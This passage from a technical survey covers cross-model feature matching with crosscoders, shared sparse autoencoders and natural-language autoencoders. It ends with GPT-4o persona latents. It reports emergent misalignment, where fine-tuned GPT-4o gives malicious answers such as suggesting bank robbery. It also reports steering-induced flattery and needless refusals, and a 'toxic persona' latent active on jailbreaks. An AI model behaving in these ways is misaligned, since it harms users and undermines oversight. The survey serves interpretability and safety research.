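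| 2 | (1.2, 1.6) | (0.03, 0, 0.04) | 2 and 0.05 | 0.98 |
| 3 | (0.3, 0.4) | (0, 1.2, 0.9) | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.25 |

When latent 1 has the value 2, it adds (1.2, 1.6) to the rebuilt vector for A and (0, 1.2, 1.6) to the one for B, so the two models share it. Latent 2 adds almost nothing to the vector for B. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a preliminary note from Anthropic by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, counts a latent as exclusive to one model if R is above 0.95 or below 0.05. By that rule, latent 2 is exclusive to A, while latent 3 leans towards B but is not exclusive to it.

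### Why joint training favours shared latents

In the original design, the crosscoder's loss is

loss = ‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

Suppose that on each token where it is active, a latent reduces the squared error by 5 and adds 3 to the penalty for each model it serves. A latent exclusive to one model then lowers the loss by 2, and a latent shared by two models lowers it by 4. If the dictionary has room for only one of them, training favours the shared latent unless the exclusive one is active on more than twice as many tokens. A TopK rule creates a similar incentive without a penalty, because a shared latent takes up one of the k places and reduces the error in both models.

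Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found signs of this competition when they compared a base model similar to a smaller Claude 3 Sonnet with a fine-tuned version. Exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. The same pattern appeared in a toy model with 700 true features and 1,024 latents, but not in one with 450 true features and 4,096 latents. They believe real dictionaries are crowded, like the first toy model, because even their largest SAEs come nowhere near covering everything a model represents.

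Small choices in the loss also affect how much sharing appears. The penalty above adds the two decoder lengths separately, so two directions of length 1 count as 2. If it instead used the length of the two directions joined into one vector, they would count as √2, about 1.41. Adding a direction in the second model to a latent that already has one in the first would then raise the penalty by 0.41 instead of 1. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that this version produces no exclusive latents.

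Exclusive latents can also be misleading. In the same comparison, the base and fine-tuned models had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents, and the interpretable ones were active in similar contexts, such as chatbot behaviour. Both models may represent the same concept but combine it with slightly different other features, so the crosscoder learns a separate latent for each model. A latent's R value therefore depends on the training objective as well as the models, so it can't show by itself whether a feature recurs.

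### Reserving latents for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, counter the bias by dividing the dictionary before training. In their dedicated feature crosscoder, some latents can contribute only to model A, others only to model B, and the rest to both. An A-only latent has no decoder direction for B, so training cannot turn it into a shared one.

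They tested the design on synthetic data with 2,048 known concepts, including 51 exclusive to each model. It recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but it also usually labeled more shared concepts as exclusive. They consider this tradeoff acceptable for safety work, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a false alarm.

They then compared two pairs of open models: Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3 8B. They trained each crosscoder on 100 million matched positions from the models' middle layers, half from web text and half from chats. The dedicated design explained as much variance as a standard crosscoder (82%). In the standard crosscoder, the 500 latents most skewed towards Llama had an average R of 0.89, below the 0.95 cutoff.

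Llama may also have a feature whose latent is reserved for Qwen. To check, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a separate linear map between the two models, as in model stitching, and used it to translate the latent's direction into the other model. They steered both models with the latent and had Claude rate the similarity of the results from 1 (different) to 5 (identical). The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so 5 is the most exclusive. Reserved latents scored 5 far more often than the standard crosscoder's most one-sided latents, though many still scored lower.

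The following latents all scored 5:

| Model | Exclusive latent | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Adding it produced propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and subtracting it produced a more truthful answer in place of a refusal |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | American exceptionalism | Adding it turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority |
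| gpt-oss-20b | Refusal on copyright grounds | Subtracting it stopped the refusals, and adding it made the model refuse to give a sandwich recipe |
| gpt-oss-20b | ChatGPT identity | Adding it made the model call itself ChatGPT |
| DeepSeek's Qwen3 8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Much the same as in Qwen3 8B |

Across 30 prompts, steering with the two political latents changed the model that had them and barely affected the other. The DeepSeek result is weak evidence of recurrence, since DeepSeek started from a Qwen model. Jiralerspong and Bricken found these examples by searching the labels for concerning topics and then testing the candidates. They say most of the latents in the exclusive sections capture no meaningful difference in behaviour. In three runs with the same settings but different seeds, the main Chinese Communist Party latent appeared every time, but the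 American exceptionalism latent appeared only twice.

When a latent is exclusive to one model, the other model may still have the related knowledge. Llama, for example, can describe the Party's positions but seems to have no single direction that does what Qwen's does. The exclusive features here also include refusal and the assistant's identity. The researchers chose the size of the exclusive sections, usually 5%, so the share of latents in them doesn't measure how similar the models are.

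Sycophancy gave a different result. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a sycophancy vector for Llama computed without a crosscoder, found the shared latents closest to it, and averaged those latents' directions in Qwen. Adding this average to Qwen's activations made Qwen flatter users much as Llama did when steered with the original vector. No single latent had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with Llama's vector, so the behaviour transferred through a group of latents rather than one sycophancy latent.

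### SharedSAE

A crosscoder computes one activation value for each latent from both models, so it can't show whether each model would have activated the latent on its own. *SharedSAE* (2026) makes this testable by giving each model its own encoder and decoder for one shared set of 32,768 latents. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues trained it on four open base models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, each with its own tokenizer: Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 1B.

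The four tokenizers split text differently, so an alignment program compares the decoded text from all four models and keeps extending whichever piece is shortest until they all match. For example, "198" and "9" in one model line up with "1989" in another. The program then keeps each model's activation at the last token of its piece, where the model has processed the whole piece. In the run of 4 million positions, 93% of the pieces were single tokens in every model, and the program discarded about 7% to 9% of each model's tokens.

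Next, the method selects 128 latents for the position. It scales each model's list of encoder activation values to length 1, adds the lists and keeps the latents with the largest sums. Suppose it must keep one of three latents, whose values are (3, 4, 0) in one model and (0, 300, 400) in another. Adding the raw values gives (3, 304, 400), which selects the third latent only because the second model's numbers are larger. Adding the scaled values gives (0.6, 1.4, 0.8), which selects the latent that both models activate. In an early version without scaling, Gemma's values made up 93% of the total. The scaling affects only the selection, so each model's decoder still receives the original values.

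In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model selects the latents for all four. This prepares each encoder to work alone, as it must when someone studies just one model. When Gemma selected the latents alone, its explained variance was 16% in an early version without these steps, compared with 73% with them.

Finally, the loss includes a cross-reconstruction term, which measures how well each model's latent values, after rescaling, reconstruct the other three models' activations through those models' decoders. If latent 500 meant "Tuesday" in Qwen and "food" in Llama, Qwen's latent values would reconstruct Llama's activations badly, so training pushes each latent towards one meaning in all four models.

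When each model selected latents on its own, SharedSAE explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for SAEs trained separately on each model. The shared dictionary therefore kept 96.6% of their performance. It did better than two earlier designs for shared dictionaries, the universal SAE and SPARC. In the universal SAE, first built for vision models, a randomly chosen model encodes each batch and all the models decode it. SPARC selects latents from the unscaled sum.

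Ognev and colleagues also correlated each latent's activation values between pairs of models:

| Comparison | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Separate SAEs of different models, each latent with its best match | 0.43 |
| Separate SAEs of Qwen3 from two seeds, each latent with its best match | 0.77 |
| SharedSAE, each model selecting alone | 0.79 |
| SharedSAE, all models selecting together | 0.90 |

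The correlation when each model selects features alone is 1.8 times that for separate SAEs matched afterwards. The 0.77 is the seed baseline, this time measured by activation values. Separate SAEs of different models agree far less than that, so random variation between SAEs doesn't explain the whole gap, although this baseline comes from one pair of seeds on one model. Differences between the models apparently lead separate SAEs to divide up activations differently, even though one shared dictionary describes all four models almost as well.

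### How much of the agreement comes from the training objective

Some of SharedSAE's agreement comes from the loss. In a smaller early version, removing the cross-reconstruction term left each model's explained variance almost unchanged but reduced the median correlation from 0.87 to 0.70. So the four encoders can describe their models about equally well with latents that agree less. Both versions still selected latents jointly, so even the 0.70 correlation didn't arise independently.

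Comparing the decoder directions gives a check that doesn't depend on selection. Their arrangement in the four models had an SVCCA score of 0.34 and an RSA score of 0.31, against 0.17 and 0 for shuffled pairs. That SVCCA score is about half of what Lan and colleagues and Son and colleagues found for the middle layers of Gemma 2 models, which come from one family. Ognev and colleagues accept that this evidence is weaker than their correlations.

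Ognev and colleagues found that only 24 of 32,768 latents, or 0.07%, were active in just one model. They first looked for latents that were often selected in only one model, then removed the selection step and checked whether the other models' encoders responded to the same text. Jiralerspong and Bricken found whole sets of exclusive latents by reserving space for them, so this low number may reflect SharedSAE's design more than how much the four models have in common.

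Ognev and colleagues also froze the dictionary and attached new models to it by training only a new encoder and decoder for each. When they left out one of the four models and attached it later, it reached 97% to 98% of the variance explained by its own SAE. The chat version of Llama 3.2 1B matched its own SAE, although the dictionary had been trained only on base models. Both results show that the new model's activations fit the existing latents, but training again favored that fit, because the new encoder learned to reproduce the latents that the original models selected.

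### Labels and effects transfer unevenly

One dictionary would be most useful if a label written for one model held for the others. Ognev and colleagues tested this on 100 latents with FADE, a scoring system whose clarity score measures whether a label is specific and unambiguous. A single label reached their threshold of 0.9 in 10.6% of the latent and model combinations. Labels for the separate SAEs did no better, passing in 4% to 10% of cases, so sharing a dictionary didn't cause the low pass rate.

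They then scored the labels that passed in at least one model, about 17% of those tested, in all four models, and average clarity was 0.85. When they wrote a label from each model's own examples and kept the clearest, coverage rose to 30% and average clarity to 0.89. Both averages include the model in which the label had already passed, which biases them upward. So the evidence that labels transfer covers less than a third of the latents tested.

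The result was more impressive for a hand-picked set of 90 latents, where an independent label from each model named the same concept in 88 cases. But Ognev and colleagues drew these mostly from latents that all four models used widely and activated in similar ways, and only 15 of the 90 concerned abstract topics or kinds of discourse.

Latents' effects on the output were less consistent across models than their labels were. FADE's faithfulness score measures whether intervening on a latent has the effect its label describes. Its correlation between models was 0.37 to 0.46, compared with about 0.9 for clarity. Steering with 12 latents at twice their usual strength raised the share of outputs showing the labeled concept by 30 to 42 percentage points in each model, while random latents had almost no effect. Latents for topics such as geology often worked in all four models, but latents that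 detect particular words, such as month names, worked in none.

Ognev and colleagues also searched for latents in 13 concept families taken from earlier SAE research, including Templeton and colleagues' work on Claude. For each family, they wrote eight pairs of contrasting texts, looked for a latent that responded in all four models, and checked its strongest activations on other text. Most candidates failed because they responded to a related topic instead of the concept. They report six latents, for praise, negative emotion, hedging, hypothetical clauses, programming operations and instructions, but none for deception, flattery or insecure code. The test texts about moral wrongdoing led to the negative-emotion latent, which is most active on words such as "terrible" and "harsh", so a latent can respond to texts about wrongdoing in every model and still represent something broader.

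### Aligning the models before training the SAE

In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) align the models' activations before training the SAE. They train a pair of linear adapters for each model, one to map its activations into a common space of 3,072 dimensions and one to map them back. Two small networks shared by all models help with this. The loss rewards accurate reconstruction within and between models and pulls together the vectors that different models produce for the same text. Once this space is fixed, they train one ordinary TopK SAE on it, without labels for which model each vector came from.

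The source models were versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3 with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. After training the SAE, Kim and colleagues attached OLMo 2 7B by fitting only its adapters. For each pair of models, they compared the 32 latents that each model activates on the same text, dividing the number active in both by the number active in either. This overlap was 0.59 to 0.61 for every pair, including pairs with OLMo, which means that about 24 of the 32 latents were the same. Random sets would overlap by about 0.001.

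In SharedSAE, when two models select their latents independently, they have 78 of 128 in common on average, or about 0.44 of all the latents that either model selects. This doesn't show that the adapter method is better, because Kim and colleagues use fewer latents per token and a layer halfway through each model, while SharedSAE's main results come from about 85% of the way through. Kim and colleagues' examples are convincing for simple concepts. For instance, one latent was active on "Pakistani" in Llama, "Swedish" in SmolLM2 and "Egyptian" in OLMo.

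The study shows that models can share latents after their activations are mapped into a common space, which is weaker than showing that they have the same features to begin with. For example, the SAE was not trained on OLMo's activations, but OLMo's adapter had learned to place each text close to the average position that the other four models gave it. The common space also has fewer dimensions than OLMo's own, and mapping OLMo's activations into it and back lost about a quarter of their variance. The comparison would miss any feature that existed only in the lost part.

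The five models had also passed a screening test. Kim and colleagues fitted a linear map from each candidate model to Llama's space and kept the candidate only if the map usually picked out the matching text from 4,096 options. Candidates scored either at least 90% or at most 5%. The 0.6 figure therefore describes only models that already aligned well with Llama, and an untested proprietary model could score in either range.

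### What a proprietary model's developer would have to do

Every method here needs activation vectors from each model on matched text, so only Anthropic could include Claude 3 Sonnet and only OpenAI could include GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Anthropic's researchers trained crosscoders on their own unreleased models, but compared them only with other Anthropic models. None of the teams paired a proprietary model with an open one. The closest comparison included gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

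A developer could attach its model to a public dictionary without releasing any weights, then publish which latents were active on an agreed set of texts. Computation probably isn't the main obstacle. SharedSAE took 45 to 49 minutes on one GPU to attach each left-out model, and Kim and colleagues needed only 10,000 text positions to attach OLMo accurately. A much larger model would take more computation, and nobody has tested either method at that scale.

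## Matching when one model's dictionary is closed

Without activations from the closed model, outsiders have to match its latents using only what the developer chose to publish. No published study seems to have scored latents from a closed dictionary against latents from an open one. A lack of resources is unlikely to be the reason, because most of the tests below need only a few hundred passages and a model that fits on one GPU.

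### What an outsider has to work with

Outsiders can see a label, highlighted passages and sometimes a steering transcript for a Claude 3 Sonnet latent, and example documents for a GPT-4 latent. They don't have the decoder direction, activation values on other text or most of the other latents, so they can't tell whether a different Claude latent would be a better match, or whether the Claude latent is active on the passages that most activate its supposed counterpart.

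Templeton and colleagues took the published passages from the Pile and Common Crawl, two public research collections, so an outsider may be able to find the rest of a document. They included the passages that activate each latent most strongly and random samples from evenly spaced bands between zero and the latent's highest value. The highlighting also shows where the latent is inactive, since an uncolored token has a value of zero. But none of the text uses the chat format from Claude's fine-tuning, so it may not show clearly what a latent tied to that format responds to.

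### Comparing labels

The simplest method is to search the open dictionary's labels for ones similar to the closed latent's label, and have a person or a language model judge each pair. A label depends on who wrote it and from which passages, so an outsider does better to have one language model write new labels for both latents, using the same prompt and the same number of passages, than to use the developer's label.

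Cao and colleagues publish prompts for matching latents by caption within a single model. A language model describes each latent in one short sentence, then reads all the descriptions and picks the most related latents for each target. The prompt requires exactly k matches for every target, so a latent with no counterpart still gets k partners. An outsider using such a prompt should allow the answer "none" and also run the same search for unrelated concepts that are about equally rare. If the search finds partners for 20 of 22 deception labels and 19 of 22 gardening labels, the 20 matches are no evidence that deception is special.

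Comparing labels can show only that two features share a label, which is the lowest level on the scale. Feature splitting can also hide a real match. The single San Francisco latent in Claude's 1-million-latent dictionary splits into two in the 4-million-latent dictionary and eleven in the 34-million-latent one.

### Running the published passages through an open model

A better test is to run each passage through an open model, record which latents are active on the highlighted word, and rank the latents by how many passages activate them. A similar latent should rank near the top, but a dictionary has so many latents that some will be active on several passages by chance.

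As an illustration, suppose an outsider has 20 passages and checks one highlighted token in each. The open dictionary has 16,384 latents, and each is active on a random 1% of tokens. If the tokens are independent, the probability that a particular latent is active on exactly k of the 20 is

C(20, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k passages from 20. Adding the terms for k = 4 and above gives about 0.00004, and multiplying by 16,384 gives 0.7 latents. The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds and adds a single latent that is active on 10% of tokens.

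| Passages that activate the latent | Expected number of the 16,384 latents, at 1% of tokens | Probability for one latent at 10% of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 276 | 61% |
| 3 or more | 16 | 32% |
| 4 or more | 0.7 | 13% |
| 5 or more | 0.02 | 4% |

Matching on five of 20 passages would be strong evidence for a latent that is usually active on 1% of tokens, but weak evidence for one that is active on 10%. If the dictionary had 100 such 10% latents, about four would match on at least five passages by chance. A 10% latent would have to match on 11 passages to be as surprising as a 1% latent that matches on five. An outsider therefore has to measure how often each open latent is active on ordinary text and judge its matches against that rate.

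The test also depends on checking only one token per passage. If an outsider counted a latent as a match when it was active anywhere in a 30-token passage, a latent active on 1% of tokens would match 26% of passages by chance, and about 10,000 of the 16,384 latents would match at least five passages. Wider dictionaries need fewer matches. With a million latents and the same number active per token, each latent is active on only about one token in 6,400, and the expected number that match at least three passages by chance is 0.005.

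Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, show how much common latents can distort a ranking. They used Gemma Scope and Llama Scope latents to match items between systems that describe the same things differently, such as theorems written for two proof-checking programs. They averaged each item's latent values and multiplied each latent by log(N / (1 + n)), where N is the number of items and n is the number that activate the latent, so a latent that is active on every item gets almost no weight.

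For one pair of programs, Gemma 2 9B's latents scored 0.49 without the weighting and 0.90 with it, on a scale where 1 means the right theorem always came first. A random dictionary of the same width and sparsity scored 0.35 with the weighting. Yang and colleagues used one model to match items, rather than matching latents across two models, but the unweighted ranking has the same weakness in both tasks.

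A passage test can also miss a real counterpart. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write ten new texts resembling the passages that activate a latent, then measured the latent's sensitivity, the share of those texts that activated it. Of the 1,347 latents they tested in a million-latent Gemma Scope dictionary that had label scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. People rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate the latent indistinguishable from real examples, close to the 83% for passages that did activate it. Average sensitivity was lower in wider dictionaries.

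About 6% of interpretable latents in that sample would therefore often fail to activate on suitable text, but the sample excluded many of the harder cases. Tian and colleagues kept only latents that were active often enough to supply 15 examples and that stayed active on at least 90% of their own passages when these were shortened to leave ten tokens on each side. These two filters removed 79% of the latents they sampled from the million-latent dictionary. Anthropic's printed excerpts are also short, and an open latent that depends on earlier context might be inactive on the excerpt but active on the full document, so it is worth looking for the original.

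### Why the controls have to share the topic

Beating chance shows only that the open latent responds to something the passages have in common. Twenty passages about the Golden Gate Bridge also share San Francisco, tourism and the word "Golden", and a latent for any of these could be active on all 20. Random web text is a poor control because it lacks all of them.

Useful controls are texts on the same topic that lack the concept, such as descriptions of San Francisco that don't mention the bridge, or articles about other suspension bridges. An open latent active on 18 of the 20 bridge passages and 17 of 20 texts about the rest of the city is probably a San Francisco latent. A latent active on 12 bridge passages and none of the controls is a much better candidate, despite its lower count. If it were equally likely to be active on texts from either set, the chance of all 12 being bridge passages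 would be about 1 in 44,000. For a deception latent, the controls might be crime stories in which nobody lies.

Anthropic has published a few controls of this kind, which are more useful than the ordinary passages because they include text on which the Claude latent is inactive. Templeton and colleagues tested the code-error latent on a misspelled variable name, "rihgt", in Python, C and Scheme. It was active in all three, and also on division by zero and invalid inputs, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. Another latent was active on the name of a function that adds two numbers, and on a function that calls it, but not when the function multiplied. An outsider can run these snippets through an open model and look for a latent that is active on the same snippets and inactive on the rest.

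A latent's top passages also make it look more specific than it is. Templeton and colleagues found that all four latents they checked became less specific as activation weakened. For example, their latent for transit infrastructure activates weakly on instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. They suggest several possible causes, including the model using weak activations for uncertain cases, flaws in the SAE, and slightly wrong labels.

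Suppose a Claude latent is active on 10,000 tokens of some corpus, and the strongest 500 are about the Golden Gate Bridge while the other 9,500 are about other landmarks. All 20 top passages will be about the bridge. An open latent active only on those 500 tokens, with matching values, would pass the whole test. If the weak values are a tenth of the strong ones, the true co-activation similarity is still 0.92, because squaring gives strong activations more weight. If they are three tenths, it is 0.61.

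Templeton and colleagues argue that the strongest activations matter most because they have the largest effect on the model's behavior. To compare the whole range of activations, an outsider should use the passages from the evenly spaced bands. These passages also make a good second test because the open latent can be chosen without them. They still overrepresent strong activations, so an outsider needs the number of activations in each band to recover the true mix of strong and weak ones.

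A successful passage test is therefore partial evidence of a shared activation pattern. It can show that an open latent is active on much of the text that strongly activates the closed one, but not the reverse.

### Comparing steering outcomes

Once the passage test has produced a candidate latent, the outsider can steer the open model with it, using the developer's published prompt, and compare the reply with the one the developer published. As a control, the outsider can steer with random latents at the same strength. Whoever judges the replies shouldn't know which latent produced them. If the candidate's reply is closer to the published one than the control replies are, that is evidence of a shared effect.

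The steering strength is hard to reproduce. Templeton and colleagues set a latent to a multiple of its highest observed value at every token and left unchanged the part of the activation that the SAE doesn't reconstruct. Their examples use multiples from 2 to 20, and they report that multiples such as 100 usually make the model produce nonsense. Five times the maximum in one dictionary may not be as strong as five times the maximum in another, so the outsider has to try several settings. Each extra setting is another chance to get a matching reply by luck, so it is safer to choose the strength on one set of prompts and judge the result on another.

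In one of the better test transcripts, a user asks what a function that multiplies its two inputs returns for 1 and 2. Claude normally answers 2. With the addition latent set to five times its maximum, it answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum. This reply is easy to score automatically, and steering with a random direction is unlikely to produce both the wrong number and the matching explanation. Scoring a reply that merely mentions bridges, or sounds more flattering than usual, depends much more on the judge's interpretation.

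The published transcripts are single replies, so they give no success rate. If steering works on 30% of prompts in an open model, an outsider can't tell whether that is close to Claude's rate or far below it. An effect may also fail to match because the two latents come from different depths. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched pairs pass a test of their effect on the output, alongside how many have similar directions. In DINOv2, an image model, the share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

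### Repeating the developer's search

An outsider can also ignore the published latents at first and repeat the search that found them. This is how researchers have looked for GPT-4o's persona latents in open models. Templeton and colleagues used several techniques:

1. They gave the model a prompt about the concept and looked at the latents most active on a chosen token.
2. They used several prompts, kept the latents that were active on all of them, and dropped those that were also active on contrasting prompts.
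3. For unsafe code, they trained a simple classifier on latent values from secure and vulnerable examples.
4. They looked at latents whose directions were close to one they had already found.
5. They ranked latents by their estimated effect on the choice between two possible next tokens.

Which latents look important depends on how they are ranked. On a prompt that asks for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, Templeton and colleagues measured the effect of removing each active latent. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effects, compared with eight of the ten ranked highest by their estimate of each latent's effect. The latent for the Los Angeles Lakers mattered to the answer but ranked only 70th by activation. An outsider who looked only at the most active latents in an open model could therefore fail to find a match even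 if both models worked out the answer in the same way. Templeton and colleagues call this example somewhat cherry-picked.

A search with the developer's prompts can show that two features share a label, and gives a little evidence that they share an activation pattern on those prompts. Its main advantage is that a failed search is stronger evidence that the feature is absent than a missing label in a published list, because the outsider has looked with the same tools. Its main weakness is that someone who can keep changing the prompts, contrasts and layers until a deception latent appears will probably find one. Fixing these choices in advance and running the same search for a few unrelated concepts would show how easily it succeeds.

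A dictionary's size partly predicts which concepts it will lack. Templeton and colleagues tested 100 to 200 concepts in four categories, including chemical elements and cities. For each concept, they took the five latents most active at the end of a prompt about it, and a person judged whether any of the labels named the concept. A dictionary with N live latents had a 50% chance of covering a concept that occurred slightly less often than once per N tokens, or roughly once per 12 million tokens for the largest Claude dictionary. If the same rule holds for open models, which is untested, a dictionary with 131,000 live latents would probably lack a latent for a concept that occurs once per million tokens. The large dictionary can also lack rare concepts. Claude could list every London borough, but they found latents for only about 60% of them.

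### Natural-language autoencoders as a bridge

Outsiders can read the published labels of a closed model's features but don't have the features' decoder directions. A tool that turned text into directions would let them compare a published label with the decoder directions in an open dictionary. Natural-language autoencoders look like such a tool. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained them on three Claude models, none of which is Claude 3 Sonnet, and released versions for open models.

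The system consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation vector h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description z. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to recover the vector. Training lowers the error

‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's answer. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

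Plain copies produced nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. This gave an explained variance of 0.3–0.4, which the full training raised to 0.6–0.8. The error term doesn't require the description to be true or readable, but the starting point and a penalty for drifting from it keep the text readable.

One way to match latents across models would be to give a closed latent's description to an open model's reconstructor and look for open latents near the resulting vector. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) informally tried both steps, turning a latent into a description and a description into a vector, within one open model, Gemma 3 27B. When they gave the verbalizer an SAE direction instead of an activation, it wrote passable descriptions of some latents, though they don't know why. When they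 gave the reconstructor a latent's existing label, the cosine similarity between its output and the latent's direction was almost always very low.

They suspect the vector first needs to move closer to the model's real activations. The mismatch isn't surprising, because an activation is the sum of many latents' contributions and a decoder direction represents only one latent. Comparing the verbalizer's description with the label as text worked better, but that is another form of label comparison.

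So the bridge doesn't yet carry an outsider from a label to a direction. A developer could still use the verbalizing half to describe closed latents. Such descriptions would come from the direction itself and not from example passages, so they would be a useful check on the published labels. They have several problems, though:

- Descriptions contain false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they are usually right about the theme and often wrong about specifics, for example naming a king who isn't in the text. For matching, this means that broad themes are safer to compare than details.
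- The verbalizer is a language model with expectations of its own. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) lists these among the possible sources of plausible details that the activation doesn't support. Two verbalizers that both learned from summaries by the same Claude model might describe unrelated latents in similar terms. Descriptions of random directions would show how much of their agreement is habit.
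- A description can identify an activation without explaining it, as the title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) puts it. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an independently developed system could pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple linear classifiers were better at classifying the same activations. A reconstructor may rely on quirks of wording that its own verbalizer has learned to produce, and another model's reconstructor would have no reason to read them in the same way.

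In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that scores on all tests rose early in training but could later fall on some auditing tests. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) changed the training signal to reward descriptions that fit the whole range of compatible activations instead of a single one. In Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, this limited the growth of false claims and kept the gains in usefulness.

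The best evidence that a verbalizer works beyond its own model comes from fine-tuned copies of that model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalizers, without retraining, to 12 such copies, each trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. The verbalizers might have guessed the word from the hints, but they evidently still worked after the weights changed. However, fine-tuned copies probably keep most of the original model's activation space, whereas Claude and Gemma have no common origin, and outsiders can't fit a map between their spaces.

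### What a developer could disclose without releasing weights

The most useful disclosure would be the activation values of selected latents on a public corpus. Outsiders could run the same text through an open model and calculate each selected latent's co-activation similarity with every latent in the open model's dictionary, or with sums of latents where a feature has split. If the values were attached to character positions, they would work with any tokenizer, so Anthropic wouldn't have to reveal Claude's.

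The corpus has to be larger than a set of examples, but not enormous. In Claude's largest dictionary, fewer than 300 latents are active on an average token and about 12 million are live, so the average live latent is active on fewer than one token in 40,000. Observing it 100 times would take at least 4 million tokens. For 500 such latents, the developer would publish about 50,000 nonzero values. Most of the corpus should be ordinary web text, with chats, passages about the concepts and same-topic controls added.

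The choice of latents matters as much as the choice of text. If the developer picks only its clearest deception latents, their match rate will be weak evidence about the rest of the dictionary. Matching a random sample of live latents would give a rate to compare it with. The developer could also train a second dictionary on the same layer with a different random seed and report each disclosed latent's best match there as a baseline.

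A developer could publish two more things that would allow tests activation values can't provide. The first is the model's replies to fixed prompts under steering, with success rates and results for random latents. The second is the rank order of the similarities between latents, which is all RSA needs. The developer could publish this order without giving any latent's direction or the model's width.

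Outsiders should choose candidate latents from the open model using one part of the corpus, and only then request the closed latents' values on the rest, to avoid fitting the match to the test data. Together, these methods could show that individual latents share an activation pattern and an effect. They could not show shared family structure, which requires both full dictionaries.

Publishing the values of a few hundred latents on public text would reveal very little about a model's weights, though a developer might reasonably leave out a latent for biological weapons. OpenAI could start by adding a common set of texts to its GPT-4 viewer, including texts on which each latent is inactive.

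## Persona features

Outsiders have probably repeated OpenAI's search for persona latents in GPT-4o more closely than any other search that a developer has run on a closed model. A persona latent seems to represent a kind of character, such as a villain or a sarcastic adviser, whatever the topic. Wang and colleagues found that a few such latents strongly influence how GPT-4o behaves after it is trained on bad examples. Two other teams have described latents with similar labels and effects in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models.

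### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They named this effect, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general, emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes their main control, in which they presented the same code as material for a security course and most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared. The two training sets were nearly identical, so the apparent intent behind the code seems to have made the difference.

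The measured rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found them in 20% of samples on eight questions they had selected, but in only 6% on a broader set of 48. Rates from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

Wang and colleagues got the same effect with bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. A GPT-4o model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, and in OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini when they rewarded it for wrong answers. A reward is a single number, with much less information than a written example, so they suspect the training draws on something the model already represents. After this training, o3-mini's written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on another character,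 such as a "bad boy" persona.

### The search in GPT-4o

On each token, 64 of the GPT-4o dictionary's latents are active. Wang and colleagues chose their ten in five steps:

1. They ran the model on 44 prompts that can draw out misaligned answers, before and after fine-tuning, and averaged each latent's activation over the tokens.
2. They ranked the latents by how much this average rose, using nine misaligned models, one trained on insecure code and eight on obviously wrong advice.
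3. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 latents at one fixed strength and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment.
4. For each of the 40, they tried a range of strengths and chose the highest that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
5. They kept the ten latents with the strongest control over misalignment at those strengths.

A language model graded the answers. It counted an answer as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

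Each latent's number is its rank from step 2, so latent #10 had the tenth-largest rise. It was also the most effective at making the original model misaligned, and Wang and colleagues call it the toxic persona latent. In web text, it is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters, and in chat logs, on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's rules.

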